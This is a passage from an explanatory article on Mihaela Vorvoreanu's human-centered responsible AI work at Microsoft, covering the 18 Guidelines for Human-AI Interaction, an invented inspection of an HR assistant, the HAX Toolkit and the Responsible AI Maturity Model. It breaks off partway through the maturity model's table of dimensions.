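# Mihaela Vorvoreanu on human-centered responsible AI practice at Microsoft

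## Vorvoreanu's role at Microsoft and her view of responsible AI

Mihaela Vorvoreanu is a user-experience researcher at Microsoft who works on responsible AI, the effort to build AI systems that don't harm their users or the people around them. User experience, or UX, is the research and design work that determines how people understand and use a product. Vorvoreanu taught UX at Purdue University before joining Microsoft, where she has mostly worked on guidance for people who build AI products. She wrote the 18 Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction with many others. She also helped make a maturity model for organisations, a framework against overreliance on AI and the HAX Toolkit for planning AI features. Because teams produced all of this work, her interviews and talks are the best sources for her own views.

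In Vorvoreanu's field, a *mental model* is a user's picture of what a system does, how it works and where it fails. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up each answer in a database has an inaccurate mental model. *Overreliance* means accepting AI outputs that are wrong or incomplete, and *under-reliance* means not using outputs that are correct. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. According to Microsoft's Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative, a company-wide effort that Vorvoreanu leads, both overreliance and under-reliance can make a person and an AI system perform badly together or lead customers to abandon the product.

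### From Purdue to Microsoft

Vorvoreanu spent more than fifteen years in academia, according to Global Innovation Exchange's *Mihaela Vorvoreanu and Her Fight for Good AI* (2026), a University of Washington profile based on an interview with her. In 2015 she was an associate professor in Purdue's Department of Computer Graphics Technology, and she was listed as a "UX prof" on her speaker page for the Midwest UX conference. Microsoft credits her with creating one of the first undergraduate programs in UX design at Purdue. She also set up and led graduate programs there, according to the notes to her interview on the Cohere Podcast (2023).

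Sources differ on her current title. Microsoft's profile page, undated but still online in August 2026, lists her as Director of UX Research and Education for Aether, the company's internal research and advisory body on AI ethics and effects in engineering and research. On 26 May 2026, Global Innovation Exchange described her as a principal applied scientist at Microsoft who also teaches in the University of Washington's master's program in technology innovation.

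The dated title is the safer one to use. The director title matches her billing in 2024, when she co-edited the *Microsoft New Future of Work Report* (2024), so Microsoft may not have updated the page. Both titles may also be right, since one names a role and the other sounds like a job grade. Neither source mentions a move out of Aether. She was still working on the same subject in 2025, as first author of *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025), which reports what her team learned from trying to reduce overreliance in Microsoft products.

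### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether in 2016. Horvitz chairs it, and most of its published history comes from *Aether Committee*, a page on his website, so that history is an insider's account. Aether has a main committee and expert working groups, which investigate new problems, build tools and write guidance.

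In its early years Aether also reviewed individual cases. In 2017 one working group proposed criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, meaning products that need special review before release. A product counts as a sensitive use if its use or misuse has a significant probability of seriously injuring someone, affecting someone's legal position or life opportunities (such as access to credit, housing or a job), or restricting human rights. Reviews under these criteria led Microsoft to turn down some customer engagements and put limits on others.

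That power moved in 2019, when Aether helped form a separate Office of Responsible AI under Natasha Crampton, Aether's former chief counsel. The Office took over the sensitive-use reviews and the company's policy work. With help from Aether's experts, it also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that Microsoft teams must follow when they develop and deploy AI. Aether still advises senior leaders, the Office and engineering teams on problems that have no settled rule yet. For example, its cross-company study groups examined GitHub Copilot and GPT-4 and gave the product teams guidance months before either became generally available.

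The Office sets and enforces rules, while Aether researches and advises. Vorvoreanu's work is on the advising side. A Microsoft team that ignores the Standard is breaking company policy, but a team that ignores a design guideline may not be.

Aether's standing in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. ConductAtlas' *Office of Responsible AI and Aether Advisory Committee*, a third-party record of Microsoft's 2025 responsible AI report, describes the same division of labour, with Aether advising the leadership. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a chain of oversight that runs from a board committee through a Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, to "champions" in the product groups. Aether does not appear in that chain, but this is weak evidence of decline because an advisory body would not normally sit in a line of command.

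The Office supported more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, out of about 1,900 since 2019. In 2025 it also launched an Emerging Technologies program, which examines new capabilities such as memory and computer-using agents and gives teams early guidance where no formal policy exists. This is close to the job Horvitz describes as Aether's, and it is unclear how the Office and Aether now divide the work.

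### Why she thinks responsible AI needs UX

Vorvoreanu explained her position most fully in an interview with Arora (2023), *Why UX Designers are the Driving Force Behind Responsible AI*. The venue was friendly, since Arora was writing for Marvin, a company that sells research software to UX teams, including Vorvoreanu's. Vorvoreanu defined responsible AI as a habit of repeatedly asking, "what could go wrong? Who can be harmed? How?" Those who can be harmed include bystanders and society at large as well as users.

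Vorvoreanu's view is that engineers cannot answer those questions alone, and she gave fairness as an example. Before a data scientist can measure fairness, somebody has to find out what it means in that particular product and who has a stake in it. In a lending product, for instance, fairness might mean equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups, and a system often cannot deliver both. Choosing between them takes research with the people affected. Vorvoreanu did not claim that UX researchers can do all of this work, and Arora adds that companies may also need anthropologists, sociologists or ethicists.

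Vorvoreanu complains that companies bring UX people in too late. Data scientists get excited and start building, then call in a designer for visual details such as choosing a shade of blue. By then the team has already settled what the system is for and how it will fail. She also wants UX people to help explain systems to users. A data science team knows a system's error rates and the types of mistake it makes, but someone has to present that information in an interface ordinary people can follow, without overwhelming them with statistics.

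She made the case again in *UX Matters*, a 2024 article written with Liao and other colleagues for the magazine *ACM Interactions*. *UX Matters* describes a hypothetical hospital that deploys an AI system to recommend treatment plans. Some clinicians resist it because it adds to their workload. Others are so impressed that they accept even its wrong recommendations, which harms patients, especially women, for whom the system performs worse. UX researchers could have asked clinicians and patients what they needed before anyone chose the datasets and evaluation criteria. UX designers could have fitted the system to existing routines and added features to reduce overreliance.

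This is a persuasive argument for involving UX people, up to a point. The scenario is "inspired by true events", but it is still a scenario, so it cannot show that a hospital with UX staff on the project would have avoided the errors. Designers also can't solve part of the problem. If the model performs worse for women, a good interface can warn the clinician, but someone still has to fix the model.

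Some evidence supports the premise that builders need to ask. A Microsoft round-up of research by people affiliated with Aether cites a survey that compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US population. The practitioners often ranked responsible-AI values as less important than the public did. A team that relies on its own sense of what matters may therefore get it wrong. Bringing in a designer is also not enough by itself. Microsoft's January 2024 post *Advancing transparency* describes a study in which 23 UX designers worked through a hands-on AI design task. The designers needed model documentation that was easier to understand and interactive tools to help them anticipate failures.

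Sometimes the right answer is to withdraw a product. Vorvoreanu told Arora that Microsoft took a service meant to recognise people's emotional states off the market because research showed that such systems lack validity in recognising actual emotions, a problem no interface could have fixed.

She was also confident in 2023 that AI was nowhere near replacing UX research: "For goodness sake, you need a PhD in that!" This is a poor argument, because the qualifications people need are little guide to what software can do. Her better argument was that qualitative analysis depends on a researcher's question and goal, which a person has to supply. Even that is a judgement on the tools of 2023, and she had already conceded that AI had replaced people who transcribed interviews for a living.

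### Language models as systems of fabrication

On the Cohere Podcast in July 2023, Vorvoreanu asked listeners to think of large language models as systems of fabrication rather than information retrieval. She questioned the use of "hallucination" for the models' errors and rejected the picture of AI as superhuman. The wording here comes from the hosts' summary of the episode.

The claim rests on how a language model works. It writes its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. On its own, it does not open documents or look up records. The same process produces true and false answers, often in equally fluent prose. On the fabrication view, a model that gives a false answer is doing what it always does, whereas "hallucination" suggests a lapse in a system that normally sees the facts.

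Generative AI can make up sources, whereas a search engine returns pages that exist, even if they are useless. *Advancing transparency* mentions a lawyer who unwittingly filed a brief containing legal citations that generative AI had invented.

The claim therefore concerns users' mental models. In a September 2024 talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu reported that her team's internal research had found that most people, even advanced users, think of generative AI as traditional web search.

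"Not information retrieval" is wrong as a description of the many assistants that now search before they answer. In a typical design, the system first searches the web or a set of files, then passes what it finds to the model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Developers call this grounding. Microsoft presented grounding in search results as its main way of dealing with hallucination in Bing, and in 2026 it listed "credible-source grounding" among the safeguards in its health assistant, Copilot Health.

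A model can still fabricate when it is given the right document, and the problem is common enough that Microsoft built a deliberately difficult text-retrieval task to track and reduce it. As a result, a link can lead to a real page that does not support the sentence next to it. Users who think they are looking at search results have little reason to click the link and check. Vorvoreanu said in her 2024 talk that a list of sources makes an answer look like a research paper, so people may trust it more and check it less.

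The view overlooks errors in retrieval. The search step may pick an outdated or incorrect page, and the model may summarise it faithfully. The answer is then false even though the model fabricated nothing, so a warning about invented facts directs the user to the wrong problem. The view also understates the value of links, which at least give a sceptical reader something to check. It is also of little use for agents. Microsoft's 2026 report describes Copilot Cowork, an assistant that carries out tasks and must get explicit approval before sensitive actions. If an agent like that emails the wrong customer, neither "retrieval" nor "fabrication" is much help in describing the mistake.

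A more accurate warning for 2026 would be that the model composes its answers, sometimes from good sources, and that someone has to compare the answers with the sources.

The remark about superhuman AI has held up less well. A year after the podcast, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI*, wrote that generative AI often rivals human performance on many tasks and sometimes surpasses it. A blanket denial was therefore inconsistent with her own published work by 2024. It remains true, more narrowly, that a system can beat most people at a task and still make errors that its users fail to notice.

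### Her views in 2026

Global Innovation Exchange's profile has Vorvoreanu's most recent statements. She had drafted her syllabus to begin with fairness, but the week before the interview she decided to begin with human autonomy and agency, because "in this day and age that might be the most important thing". People happily hand over some autonomy to a dishwasher, she said, but those who start delegating their critical thinking or ethical decisions may end up "less human". This worry is broader than her earlier work on overreliance, which was about people accepting wrong answers, because it would apply even if the answers were right. She did not say which of the many tasks in between, such as drafting a difficult letter, people could delegate without that risk.

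She has also grown wary of frameworks, although she has spent years building them. She said decision-making in industry is so messy that the elegant process diagrams academics like "seem naive and disconnected". In much of her own research, she studies the constraints on people who build AI so that the guidance fits the way they work. With students, she now puts more weight on values and on the ability to argue for them in a meeting where others disagree.

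Vorvoreanu makes a commercial case to companies. A firm that harms too many of its customers will have nobody left to buy the product, so "Responsible AI is good AI." She compares the rush to release AI with building a car in such a hurry that there is no time to put in a steering wheel. The commercial argument is weaker than it sounds because it protects only customers, and by her own 2023 definition the people at risk include bystanders. A company can harm many people who aren't its customers without losing a sale. Her 2023 remark that no firm wants to be the subject of a critical article in *The New York Times* partly answers this objection, but it applies only to harms that reporters discover.

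Perhaps for that reason, she does not leave everything to companies. In 2023 she told Arora that practising responsible AI would often mean doing more than the law requires. In 2026 she talked about changing the law through voting and public participation, and about "collective resistance" by like-minded people who would not be heard if they spoke alone. The questions and the audience were different, so she may have shifted her emphasis more than changed her mind. She said that some days she feels the fight for responsible AI is not one "we can win", though she is convinced that it is worth fighting. She does not discuss catastrophic AI risk in her published interviews of 2023 and 2026 or in her 2024 talk.

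## Checking an AI product against the 18 Guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) sets out the 18 Guidelines, which are rules for how an AI product should behave towards its users. Saleema Amershi led the research, and Vorvoreanu was one of thirteen authors. The rules suit a *heuristic evaluation*, an inexpensive usability check in which evaluators inspect an interface against a list of rules.

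Designers already had lists like this for ordinary software. Two standard rules are consistency (the same action should give the same result) and error prevention (the design should stop mistakes before they happen). AI features can break both rules. A speech recogniser can work in a quiet room and fail in a noisy one, even though the user's action was the same. A phone keyboard may suggest new words after a model update, and a personalised search engine will give two people different results for the same query.

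Errors are also part of how these systems work. A spam filter's classifications are guesses, so it will sometimes bin a real message and sometimes let junk through, and tuning it to make one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Interface design can't prevent these errors, but a designer can warn people about them, make them easy to undo and keep the system's changes from disrupting anyone's work. Most of the Guidelines are about one of these three tasks.

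| When | Guideline | What the user should get |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | G1 Make clear what the system can do | A true picture of its abilities |
| | G2 Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | An idea of how often it errs |
| During interaction | G3 Time services based on context | Interruptions only at suitable moments |
| | G4 Show contextually relevant information | Information that fits the task in hand |
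| | G5 Match relevant social norms | A tone and manner that fit the setting |
| | G6 Mitigate social biases | Output without unfair stereotypes |
| When wrong | G7 Support efficient invocation | A quick way to call up the feature |
| | G8 Support efficient dismissal | A quick way to close or ignore it |
| | G9 Support efficient correction | A quick way to fix a bad output |
| | G10 Scope services when in doubt | A question, or a more modest service, when the system is unsure what the user wants |
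| | G11 Make clear why the system did what it did | Access to an explanation |
| Over time | G12 Remember recent interactions | No need to repeat things |
| | G13 Learn from user behavior | Results that come to fit personal habits |
| | G14 Update and adapt cautiously | No disruptive changes |
| | G15 Encourage granular feedback | A way to react to individual results |
| | G16 Convey the consequences of user actions | Notice of what a click will change later |
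| | G17 Provide global controls | Settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves |
| | G18 Notify users about changes | News of added or altered abilities |

### Where the rules came from

Eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to ideas in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which lists twelve principles for software that shares work with its user. Horvitz illustrated them with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment without asking. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed the whole week instead, an early version of G10.

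Horvitz derived the choice between acting and waiting from expected utility. If *p* is the probability that the person wants help, acting is worth *p* × (the value of wanted help) + (1 − *p*) × (the value of unwanted help), and waiting has a matching formula. The two are equal at some threshold, and the system should act only when *p* is above it. In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, wanted help is worth 1, an unwanted pop-up is worth 0, and leaving someone alone is worth 0.4 if they wanted help and 0.9 if they didn't. The threshold is then 0.6. If the pop-up is easy to dismiss, so that an unwanted one is worth 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.4 and the system can offer help on weaker evidence.

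The 2019 team collected 168 candidate recommendations from industry products and guidance, public articles and scholarly papers. Three members grouped them into 35 concepts, then removed those that were too vague, too specific to one kind of AI or not about AI. They removed "Build trust" as too vague. In Microsoft's 2019 announcement, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, Vorvoreanu explained that the team wanted rules that were "specific and observable at the UI level" (in the user interface). An evaluator can't see whether a screen builds trust the way they can see whether it has an undo button.

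The proposed guideline "Establish that the bot is not human" was cut for being too specific. That decision is harder to justify now that chatbots are one of the main ways people use AI.

Twenty draft guidelines remained. Eleven team members then each spent an hour looking for cases where 13 AI products or features followed or broke them. They merged overlapping rules, so falling back to a human became part of G10. They also dropped rules whose effects they couldn't see, such as being especially conservative at the beginning. The final list covers the button for dismissing a pop-up, but Amershi and colleagues left out Horvitz's expected-utility principle for calculating when the pop-up should appear. Developers apply that principle when they build the model, so an evaluator looking at the screen can't check it either.

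The team set a common format for the 18 surviving guidelines. Each was to start with a verb, run to about three to ten words and come with one sentence of clarification. The team banned conjunctions because an evaluator can't give a clear verdict on a product that follows only half of a guideline. It therefore split "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" into G7, G8 and G9. The team didn't follow the format completely, since G2 has twelve words and G14 contains an "and".

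### What 49 practitioners found

The main test was a user study with 49 people, mostly UX researchers and designers. Amershi and colleagues chose 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation, voice assistants and music recommendation. Only two of the products were Microsoft's. Each participant searched one feature of a product they knew for examples of every guideline being followed or broken, and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied".

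After the team cleaned the data, 785 examples remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 verdicts of "does not apply". Participants earned more for examples with screenshots, so these totals are a better measure of how easily a motivated evaluator can find examples than of how often the products behaved well.

Participants found many more violations than applications of three guidelines. Products often didn't show how accurate they were (G2), adequately explain what they did (G11) or offer overall settings (G17). One participant complained that a navigation app called its route the best without giving the criteria. Products did much better at making clear what they could do (G1), showing contextually relevant information (G4) and remembering recent interactions (G12).

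The two social guidelines, G5 and G6, were the least clear to participants and among those most often judged irrelevant. One participant thought a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that a navigation app treated all users as healthy because it had no way to set a walking speed. A team with only one evaluator could easily have missed this problem.

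Amershi and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that participants found every guideline followed or broken in every product category. Nobody reported a case of G10 in the two social networks or of G14 in the two activity trackers. Some participants said that a single session was too short to judge either guideline.

The team reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion and showed the old and new versions to 11 experts from the same large company. The experts preferred the new wording for all but G15. Ten of them agreed that G1 and G2 mean different things, but five still found the two hard to tell apart. G1 covers which tasks the system can do, and G2 covers how often it gets them wrong.

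### A constructed inspection

In this invented example, a company gives its staff an assistant called Docket, which answers questions from the company's documents. Docket's opening screen reads "Ask me anything about work". An employee in the Dublin office types, "How much parental leave do I get?" Docket answers "16 weeks" and links to a file named Leave Policy. Sixteen weeks is the London figure, and it comes from a file that HR replaced last year.

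Two or three evaluators should inspect Docket separately. They first agree on one feature to inspect, in this case answering policy questions, and ask the product team which documents Docket can search. For each guideline, they decide whether it applies, look for examples of Docket following it and violating it, take screenshots and give a rating.

Docket can search HR and IT files but not payroll records, so "Ask me anything" clearly violates G1, which is to make clear what the system can do. The opening screen should name the subjects Docket covers and offer a few sample questions.

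*G2, how well it does it.* A line under the text box reads "AI can make mistakes". Evaluators may disagree about whether this is enough, since one participant in the 2019 study accepted "we think you'll like" as a clear application of G2, and Docket's line is at least as explicit. But G2 is about how often a system errs, which the line doesn't show, so a fair rating is neutral or mildly violated. If the team has tried Docket on 200 real questions and it got 170 right, they could show that figure on the screen, along with the subjects where Docket did worst. Rewording the line won't fix the problem if nobody has run such a test.

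Docket violated G10, *scope when in doubt*, by guessing which office the user meant. Leave differs between offices, and the user didn't name one. Docket could have asked "Dublin or London?" or shown both figures. The evaluators should also try a question with only one possible reading, because an assistant that always asks for clarification is a nuisance.

The link partly applies G11, the guideline on making clear why the system did what it did. The employee can open the file but can't see which passage Docket used or why it chose that file over the newer one. Showing the passage with its date and office would help.

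*G9, correction.* Under G9, an employee who spots the mistake should be able to add "Dublin", or exclude the old file, and get a new answer. Docket violates G9 because the employee has to type the whole question again. The thumbs-down button belongs under G15, since it sends feedback but leaves the wrong answer on the screen.

The evaluators then compare notes and remove duplicates. They should check every "does not apply", since participants in the 2019 study sometimes used it to mean "I couldn't find this". If Docket had offered no explanation anywhere, for example, it would have violated G11. They should also ask the same question several times, on different days, because a language model may not always answer the same way.

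The clarifying question is probably the first thing to fix in Docket, because it is the only one of the five changes likely to stop the Dublin employee from getting London's figure. None of the five removes the outdated file from Docket's collection. An evaluator who didn't know that HR had replaced the policy might have rated the answer good.

### Do users benefit?

As Docket's outdated file shows, an inspection covers only what the interface reveals, and much of what matters about an AI product lies in its data and its model. Amershi and colleagues say they chose observable rules deliberately. They also concede that the list barely touches wider ethics, since a system can satisfy G5 and G6 and still damage someone's livelihood. A hiring tool could be polite, free of stereotypes and easy to correct, and it might still be wrong for the company to use it.

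The evidence also came largely from one company. The team recruited participants through mailing lists at "a large software company", and the expert reviewers worked there too. Amershi and colleagues reply that 11 of the 49 participants were interns from universities around the world, that few could have done all their training in-house, and that company values are unlikely to affect ratings of a sentence's clarity. This is a reasonable defence of the clarity ratings but a weaker one of the relevance ratings, because people who share an employer may also share a sense of what counts as a design problem.

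A bigger gap is that the 2019 study didn't measure any benefit to users. Professionals could recognise the guidelines in real products, which shows that the guidelines are relevant, but not that following them makes a product better to use.

Four years later, *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) partly filled that gap. Vorvoreanu and Amershi, two of the four authors, had helped write the Guidelines. In a factorial survey, people answer questions about short invented scenarios in which the researchers vary one or two details. The team ran 18 of these surveys, one per guideline, with US crowdworkers. Every participant read about two fictional office products, named Kelso and Ione, that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. In half the scenarios the AI worked well most of the time, and in the other half it did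 so only sometimes. Each participant saw only one of these levels.

The surveys drew 1,300 responses. Two surveys failed because participants didn't see the intended difference, and excluding them left 1,155 responses. Of these, 1,043 passed an attention check, and 904 of those (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline.

| Guideline | Difference between the two products | Preferred the one that followed it |
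|---|---|---|
| G1 | A list of what a presentation coach comments on, or a vague promise of help | 86% |
| G4 | Workplace meanings of acronyms, or standard dictionary ones | 61% |
| G9 | Suggested slide layouts that users could or could not edit | 93% |
| G10 | A choice of words when unsure, or automatic completion | 94% |
| G11 | An explanation on offer, or none | 98% |

The preferences for products that followed the guidelines are strong, but several of the comparisons gave people little reason to choose the other product. In the G9 survey, only one product let people edit a layout, and editing had no downside, so almost anyone would prefer it. The G4 choice was harder, and 39% preferred the product that broke the guideline, some because they wanted to see every definition and some because they worried about privacy.

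Participants' stated preferences also didn't always match the measured effects. For G1, 86% chose the product that followed the guideline, but none of the differences in trust, feelings or perceived quality was statistically significant. Being able to edit layouts, by contrast, had a large effect on how much in control people felt. Li and colleagues found the G11 result worrying because participants trusted the product more when the scenario only said that an explanation was available, without showing it.

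G2 was one of the two failures. The product that followed it introduced slide designs that "you might like", and the one that broke it introduced designs that "you will like". More than a third of the participants who passed the attention check couldn't tell the two apart, so the survey didn't show G2's effect as intended. This suggests that a single hedging word is a poor way to follow the guideline. G2 is also among the guidelines that products break most often, and experts have trouble separating it from G1.

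These findings all come from people reading about software. Li and colleagues say that a scenario can't replace using a product over time, and the sentence about unreliable AI seems not to have conveyed the frustration of dealing with it. The surveys are good evidence that people like the idea of most of these features, but weak evidence that the features lead to better decisions.

### How teams use such lists

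Microsoft said from the start that the Guidelines should prompt conversations between designers and engineers, not serve as a simple checklist. Interviews about similar guidance suggest that practitioners use it in roughly this way. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers, researchers and product managers about Google's People + AI Guidebook, a longer document with the same purpose. The interviewees used the guidebook to solve design problems, but also to teach colleagues and write in-house guidance. It also helped them win arguments, because a recommendation tied to a published principle was harder to dismiss as one person's taste.

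Participants mainly complained that the guidance came too late. One product manager described a data science team that worked on predicting when all of a user's search results had finished loading, though users cared only about the first three. Such a feature could pass all 18 Guidelines, because they assume that the product is worth building. Participants also had trouble measuring whether the guidance had improved anything. The study was independent of Microsoft but not of Google, since 16 participants worked at Google and two of the study's authors had helped create the guidebook, though those two didn't conduct the interviews.

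Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, studied what it takes to follow such guidelines. They collected 280 recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other industry sources, then interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organisations. In ordinary software, a designer can specify the screens and hand them to an engineer. With AI, the designer needs to know about the training data and the model's likely errors, and the engineer needs to know what users will make of them. The teams that managed this shared unfinished details between designers and engineers. Docket's problem with G2 is a small example, because a designer can't put an error rate on the screen until an engineer has measured one.

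### Generative AI and agents

The 20 products in the 2019 study included recommenders, filters and route planners. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page still presents the same 18 guidelines as best practice, but other researchers have argued that newer systems need more. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) called for a new set because generative AI changes how people interact with software and raises new ethical issues. *ADEPTS* (2025) proposed six principles for AI agents.

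The most detailed challenge comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, they argue that the 2019 Guidelines mainly suit bounded tasks such as search and recommendation. They drew 14 principles for agents from 106 research papers and arranged them in the same four phases. Several address topics that the 18 Guidelines largely omit. People and agents should be able to renegotiate who is in control as a task goes on, agents should remember a user's goals as well as past actions, and designers should actively prevent unhealthy dependency.

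Three evaluators applied the principles to nine products, scoring each from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and the companion app Character.ai −0.36. Preventing dependency averaged −1.22 across the products, and the principles about long-term use scored lowest as a group. These early results rest on less evidence than the 2019 study did. The evaluators appear to be the people who wrote the principles, and each published score is one person's rating. Many of the underlying papers studied older, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues answer that the principles describe a relationship between people and agents and so should outlast any one technology, which is plausible but needs testing.

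The first of the 14 new principles, "Set Accurate Expectations", nearly matches the wording of a draft guideline that Microsoft's team split into G1 and G2 to make it easier to check. Some of the new principles may be just as hard to rate from a screen.

The 18 guidelines still apply to much of what an agent does, because people need to know what it can do, how often it fails and how to stop it. G9 fits agents worst. Docket's user can correct a wrong answer before acting on it, but an edit button comes too late if an agent has already sent the wrong figure to 300 employees. The useful control is an approval step before the action, which none of the guidelines explicitly requires.

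Checking also takes more work when a product can respond to almost any request. *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study of 19 practitioners who evaluate products built on language models, found methods ranging from informal "vibe checks" to organisation-wide processes. The practitioners could gather evidence of problems but often couldn't turn it into fixes. Heuristic evaluation is better in this respect because a violation of G9 or G10 usually points to a particular change in the interface. But its evaluators see only the few conversations they try.

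## Planning a product and teaching its team: the HAX Toolkit and the maturity model

The evaluators found Docket's problems after the company had built it, when some fixes are expensive. Microsoft's researchers had the same difficulty when teams began applying the Guidelines. According to Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, the Guidelines affect which data a team collects and how it trains the model, so following them costs less if everyone plans for them early. The HAX (Human-AI eXperience) Toolkit, which Microsoft launched in July 2021, therefore adds planning tools to the Guidelines.

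### The tools and their upkeep

Microsoft's *HAX Workbook* (2021) is an Excel spreadsheet for a meeting at the start of a project or a redesign. The team brings a rough plan and leaves with a ranked list of Guidelines to follow and an estimate of the work each one needs. Practitioners had told the researchers that many of the Guidelines depend more on engineering than on design, so a designer can't fill in the sheet alone.

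The *design patterns* are reusable solutions to common interface problems, and they give a team several ways to follow a guideline. Microsoft's researchers derived the patterns from hundreds of examples in everyday AI products. Microsoft's *Design Library overview* (2023) explains how to search the patterns and examples by guideline, product category or type of AI.

Microsoft's *HAX Playbook* (2021) helps teams predict failures. A team answers a few questions about its planned system, and the tool lists ways a conversation with the system could go well or badly. The team can export these scenarios to its project tracker. The Playbook also has advice on simulating the system cheaply, so that people can try it before the team builds it. One common way is to have a colleague type the replies. The Playbook covers only language products such as chatbots and text prediction, though developers can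 extend the code to other products.

All of these tools were still online in 2026, but Microsoft has not kept them equally up to date. It edited the Workbook's page on 25 February 2026, but the downloadable spreadsheet is in an upload folder from May 2021, so the edit probably didn't change the tool. The Playbook's page dates from May 2023 and still describes the tool as "in preview". The Design Library's overview dates from October 2023, although Microsoft may have added entries since. The Library is probably the most useful part for a team starting now, because it has a filter for generative AI and Vorvoreanu's initiative on appropriate reliance refers practitioners to it for patterns.

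### A planning session for Docket

Suppose Docket's company had used the Workbook before building anything. Microsoft recommends bringing together people from UX, AI, engineering and project management. The company should also invite someone from HR, though Microsoft doesn't suggest this, because nobody else in the room would know which policies are current.

The group first decides which guidelines are relevant. It drops G3, on timing, because Docket responds only when an employee asks it a question. It also drops G13, on learning from behaviour, because a person's leave entitlement doesn't depend on their habits.

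For each guideline likely to matter most to users, the group then writes down what it requires from the interface, the AI, the data and the engineering. It estimates the total in T-shirt sizes. At this stage nobody can say whether a job will take nine days or fourteen, but people can usually agree that one job is bigger than another. Five rows of the invented result might look like this:

| Guideline | Benefit to users | Work needed | Size | Decision |
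|---|---|---|---|---|
| G10 Scope services when in doubt | High | Interface: ask which office. AI: recognise questions whose answer varies by office. Data: an office label on every file | L | First release |
| G11 Make clear why the system did what it did | High | Interface: show the passage used. Data: a date and office label on every file. Engineering: store where each passage came from | M | First release |
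| G2 Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | Medium | Interface: show accuracy by subject. AI: test on 200 real questions. Data: correct answers from HR | M | First release |
| G1 Make clear what the system can do | Medium | Interface: list the subjects covered. Data: an inventory of the files | S | First release |
| G9 Support efficient correction | Medium | Interface: let users change the office or exclude a file. Engineering: run the search again | M | Second release |

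Microsoft tells teams to weigh user impact against cost, but leaves the judgement to them. G10 is the most expensive row, but a team could still justify it because a wrong leave figure could do an employee real harm, and G11 needs the office labels anyway. If recognising ambiguous questions proved too hard, Docket could show the figures for every office, which Microsoft's advice on G10 also allows. G9 can wait because employees will have fewer answers to correct once Docket asks about the office.

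The spreadsheet then holds the chosen guidelines, the work, the sizes and the priorities, and the team returns to it to track progress.

Somebody in HR has to go through the files to label them, and would probably notice the outdated Leave Policy, which someone inspecting the finished screen could easily miss. This is a good argument for planning early, although the Workbook wouldn't have directly caused the discovery.

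The session has two weaknesses. The "benefit" column contains the team's guesses unless a UX researcher brings evidence from employees. And the company has already decided to build Docket, so the session comes too late to address the main complaint Yildirim and colleagues heard about Google's guidebook.

### Evidence that the tools work

The Playbook has the best-documented research behind it. Hong, Fourney, DeBellis and Amershi (2021) interviewed 12 people who worked on language products at a large technology company for *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook*. Vorvoreanu was not a co-author. Many of the interviewees' teams did no prototyping, or tested only idealised scenarios in which the AI worked. The interviewees blamed tight timelines and a lack of tools.

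Hong and colleagues built the Playbook in response and then evaluated it. They concluded that it could encourage teams to plan for failures as well as successes and give them a standard way to describe failures from the user's side. It could also serve as a "boundary object", something that designers, data scientists and engineers can all use in different ways. They present these as potential benefits, and all three concern how a team plans and talks rather than how often a released product fails.

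The evidence for the other tools is similar. More than 40 AI practitioners helped develop the Workbook, and its makers tried it with product teams. UX designers checked the patterns for usability and usefulness. Microsoft also reports that early planning across disciplines was more cost-effective. Its account includes no figures or comparison group, so the teams that planned together may simply have been better run.

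In interviews by Subramonyam and colleagues, designers and engineers on successful teams shared unfinished details with each other. This gives some independent support for the idea behind the Workbook and suggests that a joint meeting is sensible, but it doesn't show that this spreadsheet improves the result. A direct test would give the Workbook to some teams and not to others, then count the problems users run into after release. Microsoft's account of the toolkit doesn't describe such a test.

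### The Responsible AI Maturity Model

The Responsible AI Maturity Model is for the organisation around the team, because a planning tool is of little use to a team whose managers never give it time to plan. A maturity model describes, in stages, how an organisation gets better at something. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues created theirs in *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023) because most responsible-AI toolkits and checklists were for individual practitioners, and existing AI maturity models included too little about responsibility.

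The researchers began with 47 interviews with responsible-AI specialists and members of product teams. Interviewees described practices they had seen and said which seemed more or less mature, and the researchers drafted the dimensions from their answers. Then 56 Microsoft experts helped revise the dimensions and define the levels through 23 focus groups, 17 more interviews and written comments. In total, 90 people took part, some evidently in both stages.

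The result has 24 dimensions in three categories:

| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Organizational Foundations (5) | Leadership and culture; policy; compliance processes; knowledge resources; tooling |
| Team Approach (10) | Whether teams value responsible AI; when they start work on it; why they build AI products; attention to social as well as technical questions; common language; collaboration within teams; how other disciplines see UX; how ready UX staff are for AI; how specialists work with teams; how teams work with specialists |
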